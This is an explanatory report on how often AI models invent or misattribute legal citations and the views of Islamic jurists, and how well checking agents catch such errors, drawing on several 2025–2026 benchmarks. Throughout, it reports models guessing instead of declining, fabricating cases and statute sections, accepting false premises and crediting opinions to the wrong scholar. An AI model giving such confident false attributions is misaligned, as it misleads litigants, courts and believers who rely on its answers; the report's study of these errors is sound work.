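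The court papers on Al-Haroun's side contained 45 citations, 18 of them to non-existent cases. That looks more like clustered errors than independent ones, although courts may be more likely to notice the worst filings. If errors cluster, finding one false citation is a good reason to distrust all the others in the document, whereas if they were independent, it would be no evidence about the rest.

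### Guessing rates in autumn 2026

The models in both studies are now out of date. For newer models, some of the most widely available figures measure how often a model guesses when it does not know a fact. Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a test of this in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in six domains, including law.

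The company's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by an unusual denominator, the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part. GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, gave wrong answers to 59% of these questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The lowest rate on the results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is 4%, which Gemini 4 Argon reached at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort.

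The guessing rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are false. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, the highest share of any model, and had a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description implies, the model answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. That is 57% of the 21% it did not get right, so its guessing rate was close to GPT-6.2 Astra's. A model that declined nearly every question would have a much lower guessing rate, even if it could answer very few correctly.

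These rates also don't measure legal error, because most of the questions have nothing to do with law and the test asks for difficult facts from memory. A model drafting a brief chooses which cases to cite and can keep to those it knows. The rates are better evidence that when a leading model of late 2026 doesn't know an answer, it may still give one more often than not.

They are also a poor measure of change over time. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor. The later 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra may not mean that performance got worse, because Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the test in October, replacing questions that had become too easy with new ones. Comparing right answers with wrong ones over a longer period shows progress more clearly. When the test came out, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported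 that all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. A year later, on the revised questions, Fable 5.2 gave more than six correct answers for every false one.

### Is the problem fading?

The best evidence on how often models invent statute sections comes from Thailand. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on questions drawn from Thai court decisions and counted the cited sections that do not exist. Answering from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited. Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra each invented 0.2% of the sections they cited. At Fable 5.2's rate, a document with 15 independent citations would have about a 0.3% chance of containing an invented one.

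Not every current model is so reliable. GLM 5.3 Flash, a cheaper model, invented 14.9% of its sections.

The test also covers statutes, not cases, which probably makes it easier. Sections of a code are mostly numbered in sequence, so a model that guesses a wrong number will often cite a section that exists, whereas an invented case name and reference will almost never match a real decision. Citing a real section also doesn't mean the model has applied the law correctly. Even with a search tool, the best model scored 7.78 out of 10 under the Thai Bar Council's grading standard. That standard covers the verdict and the reasoning as well as the law applied, so the lost points are not all for misstatements of law.

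A citation can name the right section and still misstate the law, because statutes change. In one of the Thai cases, decided in 2014, a woman claimed her dead sister's social security payment. The Supreme Court refused because the statute did not list siblings among the heirs. They were added in 2015. A model given the current text awarded her the money, while the same model given the old text denied the claim, as the court had. A check of the section number would pass both answers. Across 13 models with downloadable weights, using the current version of an amended section lowered the score by an average of only 0.25 points out of 10.

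Evidence on misstated holdings is less encouraging. In CaseHOLD, a test built from American opinions, a model reads a passage that cites a case and picks, from five options, the holding that the court attributed to that case. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case in 1,670 of the 5,314 items, and added the option that none of the holdings applied. Six text-generating models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of the altered items, in effect crediting a real case with a ruling from another. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest rate, GLM 5.3 Flash had a rate of about 62%, and GPT-4o-mini, an old model, had the highest.

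This result is limited because Demir used mostly small, cheap models at low reasoning settings, and a list of plausible options encourages a model to pick one in a way that an open question does not. The experiment shows that some 2026 models still make this error, but not how often Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would make it in a draft. Demir also writes that the problem is not fading with newer models, but bases that claim on Liu and colleagues' experiment, which goes only as far as GPT-5.1.

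Giving a model the relevant documents helps but does not guarantee an accurate answer. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), the best system, which used GPT-5, made at least one unsupported or contradicted claim in 20.1% of its answers about European data-protection law and in 8.3% of its answers to a second set of questions. The fault was usually an isolated claim in an otherwise supported answer, which a quick reader is likely to miss.

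The rising number of court cases about false citations can't settle the matter either, since it also depends on how many people use chatbots and how carefully courts check. The measurements support the claim that the strongest models now rarely invent statutes and probably invent fewer cases than their predecessors did, though the claim about cases is an extrapolation. They do not support the broader claim that false legal attributions are disappearing.

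The error rate may also differ by user. Liu and colleagues chose the free default models because people without lawyers are likely to use them, and a near-zero rate in the best paid model is little help to someone using a weaker one. A direct test would give the same 92 prompts to current free and paid models and have lawyers read every cited case to check whether it supports the point.

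## How often do models misstate what religious scholars held?

Counting models' errors about medieval jurists is harder than counting errors about court rulings, which a lawyer can look up in a database. To check what a jurist held, a reader usually has to find the right page of a book, often in Arabic, and work out whose opinion the author is reporting there.

Unlike most tests of religious knowledge, IslamicLegalBench directly measures how often models misstate what scholars held. Elmahjub and colleagues published this test of Islamic law in February 2026. In one task, a model has to say which other jurists an author cites. The best of nine models got 39 of 83 questions fully right, and 34 of its answers contained something invented. These figures are not an error rate for everyday religious questions in late 2026, because the models are now about a year old or older and the books used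 in the test are harder than what most people ask a chatbot about.

### How the test works

An associate professor of Islamic law read 38 legal works and wrote 271 questions and answers from them. The books date from the eighth century to the twentieth and cover the four main Sunni schools, the Zahiri school, which kept closely to the literal wording of scripture, and two Shi'i schools, the Twelver and the Zaydi. The team turned this material into 718 test questions in English and kept another 31 as worked examples.

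For questions about a book's contents, the prompt usually gave the title, author, school, period and page number, but not the page's text. The models had no search tool, so they had to recall the passage, infer what it probably contained, or decline to answer.

Elmahjub and colleagues favoured texts that people discuss less online, so that models could not simply repeat memorised passages. This makes their questions harder than typical ones about fasting or prayer. It also makes the test a fairly good measure of how models perform where the earlier sections would lead us to expect the most invention, which is when the training data contains a jurist's name but little of his work.

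OpenAI's o3 model compared each answer with the reference answer and scored it as correct, partly correct, incorrect or a refusal. It also flagged as hallucinations all incorrect answers and any partly correct answers that contained material missing from the reference answer. This definition is broad, so an answer that puts a book in the wrong century gets the same flag as one that invents a jurist's opinion.

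To check the AI judge, two experts in Islamic law marked 140 of the answers without seeing its scores or each other's. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two markers agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. On the scores, kappa was 0.73 between the two experts, 0.78 between the AI judge and one expert, and 0.84 between the AI judge and the other, so the judge agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. However, all 140 answers came from tasks the researchers had classed as moderate or high in complexity. They had classed the task about cited jurists as low, so its results come from the AI judge alone.

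### Whose opinion is it?

Jurists of the same school often disagree, and their books record who held what. The *Mukhtasar* of al-Quduri, an eleventh-century manual of Hanafi law, is one of the 38 works. According to the English edition, Ta-Ha Publishers' *Mukhtaṣar al-Qudūrī* (2010), Abu Hanifa, for whom the school is named, held that a boy who shows no physical signs of puberty remains a minor until he has completed 18 years, and a girl until 17. His students Abu Yusuf and Muhammad al-Shaybani set the age at 15 for both.

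Some differences between Hanafi scholars are small. If a man acknowledges that he owes someone "from one to ten dirhams", Abu Hanifa holds that he owes nine, while two of his students hold that he owes ten. A model could easily report a genuine Hanafi opinion on such a question but credit it to the wrong scholar.

The 83 questions about cited jurists test knowledge of this kind. One concerns a book on sales by al-Shaybani and contracts in which the buyer orders goods that have yet to be made. Does the author mention another jurist's opinion on whether such contracts are allowed, and if so, whose? According to the reference answer, he does. Abu Hanifa allows them if the buyer pays an advance and specific conditions are met, such as a known type and weight. Abu Yusuf and Muhammad allow them more broadly and let the buyer accept or reject the goods on seeing them.

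The table gives the results when the prompt included worked examples. The counts follow from the percentages that Elmahjub and colleagues published.

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect | Declined | Flagged as containing invention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 31 | 12 | 1 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 | 29 | 18 | 5 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 | 18 | 14 | 22 | 20 |
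| Grok-4 | 29 | 37 | 17 | 0 | 39 |
| Qwen3 235B | 26 | 32 | 25 | 0 | 45 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22 | 35 | 26 | 0 | 44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19 | 37 | 26 | 1 | 44 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19 | 29 | 35 | 0 | 53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 25 | 42 | 0 | 53 |

(The last column overlaps with the others, so it does not add to the 83.)

GPT-5 gave only 12 incorrect answers but had 34 flagged, so at least 22 of its 31 partly correct answers contained something invented. These may be the most misleading answers in the set, because a reader who finds one of the names in the book has some reason to trust the rest, even though some of it is invented.

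Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented the least, mainly because it declined 22 questions. When it did answer, it was fully correct about as often as GPT-5 (29 of 61 answers against 39 of 82, or 48% for each), though fewer of its answers contained invention (33% against 41%). Declining spared users some false attributions, but they still could not rely on the answers it gave.

Knowing about a book helped surprisingly little in identifying whom it cites. GPT-5 correctly answered 45 of 49 questions about which school a book belongs to and 40 of 48 about who wrote it. A model can learn an author's name and school from library catalogues and encyclopaedias, but the opinions he reports on a given page may appear only in the book and its commentaries.

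The marking may also penalize models for omitting things the questions didn't ask for. The question about al-Shaybani asks only for names, but the reference answer includes what each jurist held, so a model that gave only the right names could lose marks. The reference answer also lists Muhammad, which is the usual short name in Hanafi books for al-Shaybani, the author himself. Because the question asks about other jurists, a model that left him out would have answered it as worded but missed part of the reference answer. The share of fully correct answers therefore probably understates how often the models identified the right people.

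With only 83 questions, GPT-5's 47% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 could be partly luck. The gap between the best and worst models is too large to be due to luck alone.

### What the headline figures average

GPT-5's published overall result is 67.65% correct and 21.25% hallucinated. Each figure is a plain average of 13 task scores, so every task has the same weight regardless of how many questions it contains. One more correct answer on the five-question task raises the overall percentage correct by 1.5 points, compared with 0.03 points on the 267-question task.

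| What the model had to give | Questions | GPT-5 correct | Flagged as hallucination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School of a book | 49 | 45 | 3 |
| Author of a book | 48 | 40 | 7 |
| Century of a book | 49 | 40 | 9 |
| Whether a book discusses a topic | 267 | 250 | 17 |
| Which jurists an author cites | 83 | 39 | 34 |
| A rule from a legal code | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| A list of legal conditions | 34 | 16 | 12 |
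| The difference between similar rules | 21 | 12 | 6 |
| A summary of what a code provides | 57 | 33 | 18 |
| The reason behind a ruling | 63 | 49 | 10 |
| A rule applied to a new case | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| A comparison of opposing opinions | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| The legal maxim that fits a case | 17 | 12 | 1 |
| All questions | 718 | 553 | 123 |

Counted by question, GPT-5 was correct 77% of the time and hallucinated 17% of the time. These figures look better than the published result, but they're not obviously a fairer summary. More than a third of the questions ask only whether a book discusses a topic. The team derived these questions from passages that the expert had already found in the books, so the answer was probably yes in most cases. Llama 3.1 8B, which had the lowest overall score, got 98% of them right, compared with 94% for GPT-5. A model could get such a score by always answering yes,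 without knowing the books.

Excluding that task, GPT-5 answered 303 of 451 questions correctly (67%) and hallucinated on 106 (24%). Those figures are close to the published ones. A user can't learn much about attribution from either average, because GPT-5's hallucination rate ranged from 6% on some tasks to 41% on the task about cited jurists.

The choice of average also affects what the test shows about worked examples. Elmahjub and colleagues conclude that putting sample questions and answers in the prompt barely helps. They say only two of the nine models improved by more than one percentage point, but their table shows four. GPT-5's average rose by 2.2 points. Two more correct answers on the five questions that compare opposing opinions added 3.1 points, while its other results lowered the average by 0.9.

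Counting by question makes the examples look more helpful, but mostly because of the yes-or-no task, where they may simply have taught GPT-5 to say yes. That task accounts for 21 of the 26 correct answers GPT-5 gained as its total rose from 527 to 553. On the other 451 questions, GPT-5 went from 298 correct to 303, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 292 to 290. The researchers' conclusion therefore holds, at least for these two models. Examples can show a model what an answer should look like without supplying the contents of a book it has never seen.

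Adding examples to the prompt made some models decline more often and others less. On the questions about cited jurists, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 12 without examples and 22 with them, while GPT-5 went from five to one.

### False premises about books

Of the 718 questions, 51 contain a deliberate mistake. One asks how al-Hilli organised the hadith in *al-Kafi*, a Shi'i collection that al-Kulayni compiled. Another asks about the methods of a "major Maliki work" that is in fact Hanafi. A third states that a marriage needs four male witnesses and asks what happens if only three are present. The book in question requires two men, or one man and two women.

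With worked examples in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted four of the 51 false premises, or 8%. GPT-5 accepted nine and Grok-4 accepted 13. The other five models each accepted more than 40%, and GPT-OSS-120B, the worst, accepted 44 of the 51, or 86%. (The paper's abstract has six models above 40%, but its table has five.)

The results vary widely, and the better ones are encouraging, but they concern a narrow kind of mistake. Fifteen of the 51 questions put a book in the wrong school, 15 name the wrong author, 15 give the wrong period, and only six misstate the law. A model that knows who compiled *al-Kafi* can correct the first question without knowing anything the book contains. Gemini 2.5 Pro challenged 47 of the 51 false premises but got only 31 of the 83 questions about cited jurists fully right. Its ability to correct a wrong author is poor evidence that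 it would correct a misattributed opinion.

The evidence that worked examples made models more likely to accept false premises is also weaker than it sounds. With the examples, models accepted 16 more false premises among 459 answers, and Grok-4 accounts for seven of the 16. Acceptance rose for five models, fell slightly for three and stayed the same for GPT-5. A change that small and uneven could be chance.

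### Lists and reasons

Even GPT-5, the best model overall, did worse on exact recall than on legal reasoning. It got 61 of 112 questions right (54%) on the three tasks that ask for exact conditions, distinctions or provisions, and 70 of 97 (72%) on the four that ask for legal reasoning.

Elmahjub and colleagues illustrate the contrast with two answers by Claude Sonnet 4.5 about al-Quduri's manual. The first concerns *salam*, a sale in which the buyer pays now and the seller delivers later. The question asks for the conditions that make such a sale valid, "as held by Abu Hanifa". The reference answer lists six things that the contract must state:

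1. the type of goods
2. the variety
3. the description
4. the quantity
5. the delivery date
6. the amount of the price

It adds that the seller must receive the price before the parties separate, and that neither party may transfer the price or goods owed to them before taking possession.

Claude also gave six conditions. The judge accepted four: full payment at the time of the contract, a precise specification, the quantity, and the date of delivery. The other two were that the goods be available and that the contract specify the place of delivery. The judge marked these as invented because the reference answer does not contain them. Claude received half marks and a hallucination flag.

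The researchers reused the same reference answer for one of the false premises. They stated that Abu Hanifa required exactly eight conditions and asked for a list. Llama 4 Maverick reached eight by splitting payment of the price into two conditions and adding that the seller must be able to deliver. It then said that the exact eight would have to come from Hanafi sources. That warning was sensible, but it came after a full list under Abu Hanifa's name and still treated eight as the correct number.

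Claude did much better on the second question about al-Quduri, which asked why Hanafi law generally forbids selling one debt for another and when it allows this. The reference answer gives two reasons, excessive uncertainty and the risk of usury through delay, and one exception, when one side hands over something tangible at once. Claude gave a long answer with four reasons and the right exception, and received full marks.

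General knowledge is more useful for answering the second question, but the marking may also explain part of the gap. The judge counted two conditions that Claude added to the list as inventions but did not penalise two reasons it added to the explanation, although both answers credited a Hanafi authority with more than the reference answer contained.

The number of hallucination flags for reasoning tasks also looks too low. By the researchers' own rule, the judge should flag every incorrect answer. On the questions about legal maxims, it flagged one answer from GPT-5, which gave four incorrect answers, and none from Llama 4 Maverick, which gave three. There were few questions, but the published hallucination rates for these tasks, some of them zero, don't show that models reason about law without inventing anything.

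The paper also reports about 9,605 cases in which a model failed at exact recall but succeeded at related reasoning about the same book. Nine models answering 718 questions produce only 6,462 answers for each type of prompt, so these cases must be pairs of answers. Elmahjub and colleagues explain that one failed question can be paired with several successful ones. The pattern may be real, but far fewer than 9,605 separate observations support it.

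A good explanation is weak evidence that the attribution is accurate. A model may correctly explain why a rule exists but misstate the conditions Abu Hanifa attached to it. A reader who judges the answer by its reasoning would probably trust both parts equally.

All of these results depend on reference answers that one expert extracted from the books. The researchers did not measure whether a second expert would have extracted the same ones. The two experts who later checked the marking used the same guidelines as the AI judge, so their agreement shows that the judge applied the guidelines consistently, but not that each reference answer gave the jurist's full position. If an answer left out part of that position, the judge would flag a model that included it for inventing it.

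### Multiple choice, open questions and ordinary users

Scores on other tests of Islamic knowledge are often much higher. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (Akbar, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) collects several of them. On the 10,013 multiple-choice questions of IslamicMMLU, 26 models scored between 39.8% and 93.8%. GPT-5 scored 89.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 86.2%, compared with 47% and 35% on the questions about cited jurists.

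The difference in format probably explains some of the gap, but not all of it, because the two tests also cover different material. A model given four options only has to recognise the right name, and can rule out some of the others. Someone who asks a chatbot what the Hanafi jurists held doesn't supply a list of possible answers.

Models can also do well in areas of law that work by calculation. Akbar and colleagues found that o3 scored 93.4% and Gemini 2.5 scored 90.6% on Islamic inheritance problems, which involve dividing an estate into shares by fixed rules. Four other systems, including the Arabic-focused models Fanar and ALLaM, scored below 50%. A correct share shows that a model can apply the rule, but not that it can identify which jurist held it or where he wrote it down.

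Language also affects accuracy. IslamicLegalBench is in English, although scholars wrote most of the books in Arabic. In FiqhQA, an earlier test of rulings on worship, GPT-4o got 46% right in English but only 28% in Arabic, which suggests that at least one older model does worse in the language of the sources.

A newer Arabic benchmark, IslamicTurathBench, makes it possible to separate some of these factors. Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues (2026) present it in *A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*. Named after *turath*, the inherited scholarly tradition, it has 3,465 questions based on 35 works in seven fields, from hadith studies and law to theology and Sufism. Of these, 2,276 offer four options, 417 come with the passage that contains the answer, and 772 are open questions with neither. A model that does well with the passage but badly without it likely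 has a problem with recall, while one that does badly in both cases may not understand the text. A panel of scholars also answered 148 of the questions to provide a human baseline, but they were generalists, so a model that outscores them would not necessarily outscore a specialist.

The benchmark is less useful for measuring confusion between schools. All six of its law books come from the Shafi'i tradition, and Gaben and colleagues say they don't claim to cover every school. The experts also kept the reference answers to the open questions narrow, because scholars can legitimately disagree and a question might otherwise have several good answers. This makes the marking more reliable but leaves out some of the disputes in which a model is most likely to credit a view to the wrong person.

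None of these tests closely resembles what ordinary users do. Akbar and colleagues tried to come closer by having people in Australia and the United Kingdom put prepared questions to six AI systems. The 50 questions included whether music is allowed and what the different opinions are, what to do after missing a prayer, and the ruling on tattoos. Some asked directly for a source, such as a hadith about intentions.

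The systems were most reliable on subjects where scholars broadly agree, such as honesty and other ethical teachings, and much less reliable on law and on differences between schools. Akbar and colleagues found incomplete references to hadith, claims they could not verify, missing attributions to scholars and occasional hallucinations. A missing attribution does not misquote a scholar, but it leaves the reader unable to find out whose view the answer gives.

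The answers from the two countries mostly agreed in meaning but differed in which references they gave and how complete those references were. Two people could therefore ask the same question and receive much the same advice, but with different authorities cited. This matters when measuring false attributions, because a single answer is only one sample of the sources a chatbot might cite.

This study is closer to real use than the benchmarks, but its evidence is thinner. The researchers based their conclusions on only 25 questions, from the five of ten question sets that had complete responses. The paper also misattributes some results. It credits the top IslamicMMLU score to Gemini 3 Flash in one place and to Gemini 2.0 Flash in another, and it attributes o4-mini's result on a general test of facts to GPT-4o mini a few pages later. Its broad finding, that models do worse where scholars disagree,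 fits the other evidence, but the study is not a good basis for estimating how often they err.

All of these measurements concern Islamic texts. Other religious traditions have similar structures of authority. The Talmud, for instance, records disputes between named rabbis, and a model could credit one of them with his opponent's view just as it could confuse Abu Hanifa with Abu Yusuf. The error rates from the Islamic tests don't carry over to other traditions, because they depend on how much of a tradition's literature a model was trained on, in which languages, and how often other writers repeat who held what. To find out how often models misquote the rabbis of the Talmud or the church fathers, a researcher would need to build a test from their texts, with reference answers from people who know those texts.

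## Can a false attribution be caught by checking it against the source?

Checking programs now catch nearly every citation to a case that doesn't exist. They are less reliable when the case is real but doesn't support the claim it is cited for. When false citations are rare, even a good program can flag more correct citations than false ones.

A full check of an attribution has five steps: finding the source, confirming that its name and reference belong together, comparing any quotation word for word, deciding whether the text supports the claim, and identifying whose view it presents. An index is enough for the first two steps. Comparing a quotation requires the full text, and the last two steps require understanding it.

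### Looking up the case

Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a test for programs that check citations. They took 1,000 short excerpts from briefs that lawyers had filed in federal appeals courts before 2022, too early for ChatGPT to have written them, and planted their five types of error in half of the excerpts. They added 300 statements of court holdings that models had written for Dahl and colleagues' study. Of the 4,499 citations in the finished test, 1,107 (about a quarter) are false.

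The checkers were *agents*, models that choose and carry out a series of actions with software tools. An agent could look up a reference in CourtListener, open and search an opinion, or search the web. It kept a written record that marked each citation, quotation and holding as correct, false or pending, and updated the record after every action. It could take up to 30 actions.

One brief cited *Walters v. Benedict College* under a Westlaw number that had no match in CourtListener. GPT-5 searched the web and found a federal court document that cited the case under the same number. It then found nothing on Google Scholar but still accepted the case as real, reasoning that an unpublished order might exist only in Westlaw.

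Liu and colleagues ran the agents on 390 of the entries. GPT-5 found 265 of the 314 errors, a *recall* of 84.4%. It also raised about 385 false alarms, nearly one per entry, so its *precision*, the share of its alarms that were right, was 40.8%. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, running on the model Opus 4.8, found about 197 errors and raised about 60 false alarms, for a recall of 62.8% and a precision of 76.1%. A lawyer about to sign a brief might prefer GPT-5's result, because a false alarm takes a few minutes to check and a missed fake can do much more harm. A clerk who screens hundreds of filings would probably prefer Claude Code's.

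Access to sources made a large difference. Without the tools, GPT-5 found only 58.2% of the errors. With them, its results by type were:

| Type of error | Number in the test | Found by GPT-5 | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-existent citation | 31 | 31 | 100% |
| Mismatched case name | 57 | 57 | 100% |
| Incorrect pincite | 53 | 28 | 52.8% |
| Verbatim misquote | 42 | 40 | 95.2% |
| Content misrepresentation | 131 | 109 | 83.2% |

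(The counts follow from the published percentages.)

The perfect score on non-existent citations comes from a fairly easy version of the task. To be sure that the planted citations were false, Liu and colleagues cited law report series that do not exist, such as a fourth series of the *California Reporter*. Chatbots usually invent cases in real series, where the made-up number may belong to another case. A checker then has to notice that the case names differ. GPT-5 also did that every time, so the result probably holds for citations invented by chatbots too.

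GPT-5 missed 49 errors, many for reasons that had little to do with law. It did not reach 18 of them within its 30-step limit, and it missed another 15 because it stopped early, overlooked part of the excerpt or gave its answer in the wrong format. A higher limit would help, but real briefs are much longer than these excerpts, which had a median of two citations each. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000. GPT-5 used about 4.4 steps per citation, so checking that brief could take more than 4,000 steps, or somewhat fewer if it cites the same cases repeatedly.

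### When the database has gaps

A failed lookup proves that a case is fake only if the database is complete. CourtListener is not. Of the 27,949 different citations in the original briefs, it lacked 2,854, or about 10%, mostly ones with Westlaw or Lexis numbers. (Lexis is Westlaw's main commercial rival.)

The test entries contained 132 real citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 87 of them as false, GPT-5 flagged 33, and Claude Code flagged 14. Weaker models seemed to treat a failed lookup as proof that a citation was false. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the citations through other sources and left 33 undecided. Claude Code often searched for the opinion itself instead of its number, which reduced false alarms but left the number unchecked.

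The 33 missing cases account for only roughly a tenth of GPT-5's about 385 false alarms, or somewhat more if the agent also flagged quotations from those cases. Closed databases are a bigger problem for checking pincites, because free copies of opinions often lack the page numbers needed to confirm them.

American court opinions are in the public domain, but the federal courts' online system charges by the page, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a search. So the same checker will probably work better for a law firm with a Westlaw subscription than for someone representing himself. CourtListener also doesn't record whether a precedent is still good law, so a citation can pass every check described here even if a later court has overruled the case.

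Canada has a free national database, CanLII, with nearly complete coverage of decisions since 2001. In a 2025 case, the Human Rights Tribunal of Ontario wrote that confirming whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Liu and colleagues point out that an American court could not reasonably assume that checking is this simple.

### Quotations and page numbers

Once a checker has the full text, finding a misquotation mostly means searching for the exact words. GPT-5 found 40 of 42 misquotations, although the planted ones differed from the original by only a word or two.

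*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) gives an example that shows why the search has to be for the exact words. A court filing cited a genuine 2003 decision in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* for a quotation that included the sentence "The duty to supervise is nondelegable". The sentence does not appear in that decision, though the idea fits the principles in the series of *Zubulake* rulings. Someone who remembered those rulings might accept the quotation, but a text search would show that the sentence is missing.

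GPT-5 found only 28 of 53 wrong page numbers, though page numbers look just as easy to check. Missing page numbers are one reason. Of the opinions the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers. In one excerpt, GPT-5 had to check two phrases that a brief quoted from pages 608–609 of *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*, a Supreme Court decision. It found both phrases in an unpaginated copy and was still looking for the pages at step 28. According to one search result, one of the phrases was on page 605, in a quotation from an earlier case. GPT-5 left the page reference as pending and did not flag it.

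Verma removed the data problem by giving models the text of the cited page. He took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs, changed either the case or only the page number, and asked whether the cited text supported the claim. Across 14 model configurations, the results depended heavily on how similar the substitute was to the original:

| What Verma changed | Caught in court opinions | Caught in briefs |
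| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole citation, to an unrelated case | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| The whole citation, to another case cited nearby | 74–93% | not tested |
| Only the page number | 37–61% | 52–83% |

Missing page numbers cannot explain the last row. When the models failed, they accepted a page because it discussed the right topic, even though it did not support the particular claim.

Some of those failures may involve pages that do support the claim, because a point of law can run over several pages of an opinion. Verma had three legal analysts label 23 citations from each source, and their judgments matched the intended labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. That is good agreement on a small sample, but some pages could still be mislabeled.

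The models that caught the most wrong pages were not always better judges, because some also flagged more sound citations. GPT-4o caught 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions but flagged 35% of the sound citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37% and flagged only 4%. When told to verify support at the cited page, the models caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. Extra reasoning improved GPT-5.4 on both measures, raising the share of wrong pages it caught from 49% to 60% and slightly reducing its false alarms.

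### Does the text support the claim?

GPT-5's 83.2% recall on misrepresented content in LePhantomCite probably makes the task look easier than it is. In the full dataset, 258 of the 416 misrepresentations come from the 300 model-written holdings, so a checker that flagged all 300 without reading anything would be right about 86% of them.

Demir and Canbaz tested support more directly. Their benchmark, PARCEL, has 3,396 claims about 85 decisions of New York's highest court, and the models received the full text of each decision. The claims imitate the short notes that lawyers put in brackets after a citation to explain what the court held or why it matters. In this *entailment check*, a model labels each claim as supported by the decision, refuted by it or not found in it. A quarter of the claims are supported, half refuted and a quarter not found.

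For someone who relies on the check, the worst mistake is to approve a false attribution. Demir and Canbaz measure this with the *false entailment rate*:

false entailment rate = refuted and not-found claims labelled as supported ÷ all refuted and not-found claims

The rate ranged from 3.5% for Gemini 3 Flash to 19.2% for Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model. On average, the seven models accepted 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4% of the claims that it did not address.

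Llama accounts for much of that gap because it accepted nearly half of the not-found claims. Without it, the averages are 4.3% and 9.9%. Gemini 3 Flash did almost equally well on both (3.4% and 3.7%), so a model can learn to notice missing support, but most of those tested were worse at it.

One reason is that a model can't conclude from any single sentence that a decision never addresses a claim. It has to rule out every passage that might address it, which is harder when the decision is long and the claim is plausible.

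Models also fill gaps in a source from memory. One claim described a case as an appeal from a conviction for leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was injured. The decision gives only the number of the section of New York's traffic law that the defendant violated. Most models accepted the claim, apparently by relying on memory for what that section covers. Demir and Canbaz count this as an error because the description does not appear in the decision. Their standard is strict, since the claim is true and a lawyer who looked up the section would accept it. Filling gaps this way becomes dangerous when a model is right about the law in general but the court in question never ruled on the point.

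A model wrote the claims, and each label is based on the instructions the model received, so some labels may be wrong. The gap between contradicted and unaddressed claims is probably real, but the exact rates are less certain.

The hardest claims to check were what Demir and Canbaz call phantom citations, which credit the court with discussing a relevant precedent that it never mentioned. The models labelled only 72% of these correctly, with Llama at 24% and Gemini 3 Flash at 95%. Such claims look plausible because the precedent suits the topic and the model may know it well from training. A text search would settle most of these cases by showing whether the decision names the precedent, so a model combined with text search should do better here than a model alone.

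Checking whether a source supports the claim matters even after a writer has removed every invented source. *LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) scored the citations in Chinese legal research reports on whether the source exists, whether the report describes it faithfully, and whether it supports the point at issue. The three scores are multiplied, so a citation with 0.9 on each gets about 0.73 overall. Revising the reports with feedback on all three improved the citations more clearly than only removing sources that did not exist.

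Li and colleagues also found that better research tools can create more opportunities for error. When they added a case search tool to a Qwen model that could already search statutes, its score for the amount of legal evidence rose from 0.34 to 0.49, but its score for trustworthy citations fell from 0.80 to 0.74.

### Whose view is the text giving?

To test whether models notice who is speaking, PARCEL includes claims that swap the majority and the dissent. The models labelled 86% of these claims correctly, compared with 97% of claims that changed a condition in the ruling, for example from "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of".

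A model can catch a changed condition by comparing the claim with one passage, but to catch a swapped opinion it also has to know who wrote that passage, and the judge's name may be many pages earlier. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B each got only 77% of the swaps right, while GLM-4.7 got 98%.

A program could reduce this problem by splitting a decision into its opinions and labelling every passage with its author before the model reads it. That would not help with passages in which a judge summarises a party's argument or quotes another court. PARCEL has no category for those passages, so its 86% covers only part of identifying the speaker.

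### How many alarms are right?

The precision of a checker depends on how common false citations are in the documents it reads, as well as on how good the checker is. Let b be the share of citations that are false, r the share of those that the checker finds, and f the share of sound citations that it wrongly flags. Then:

precision = r × b ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose r is 84.4%, as for GPT-5 in LePhantomCite, and f is 10%. The 10% is a realistic assumption. Verma measured false-alarm rates of 11.6% for GPT-5 and 11.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on court opinions, and a program that simply flagged every citation missing from CourtListener would wrongly flag about 10% of real ones.

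The table applies these figures to 10,000 citations at the three error rates that Liu and colleagues found in drafts by ChatGPT models.

| Share of citations that are false | False citations found | False citations missed | Sound citations flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% (early GPT-3.5) | 2,110 | 390 | 750 | 74% |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 555 | 102 | 934 | 37% |
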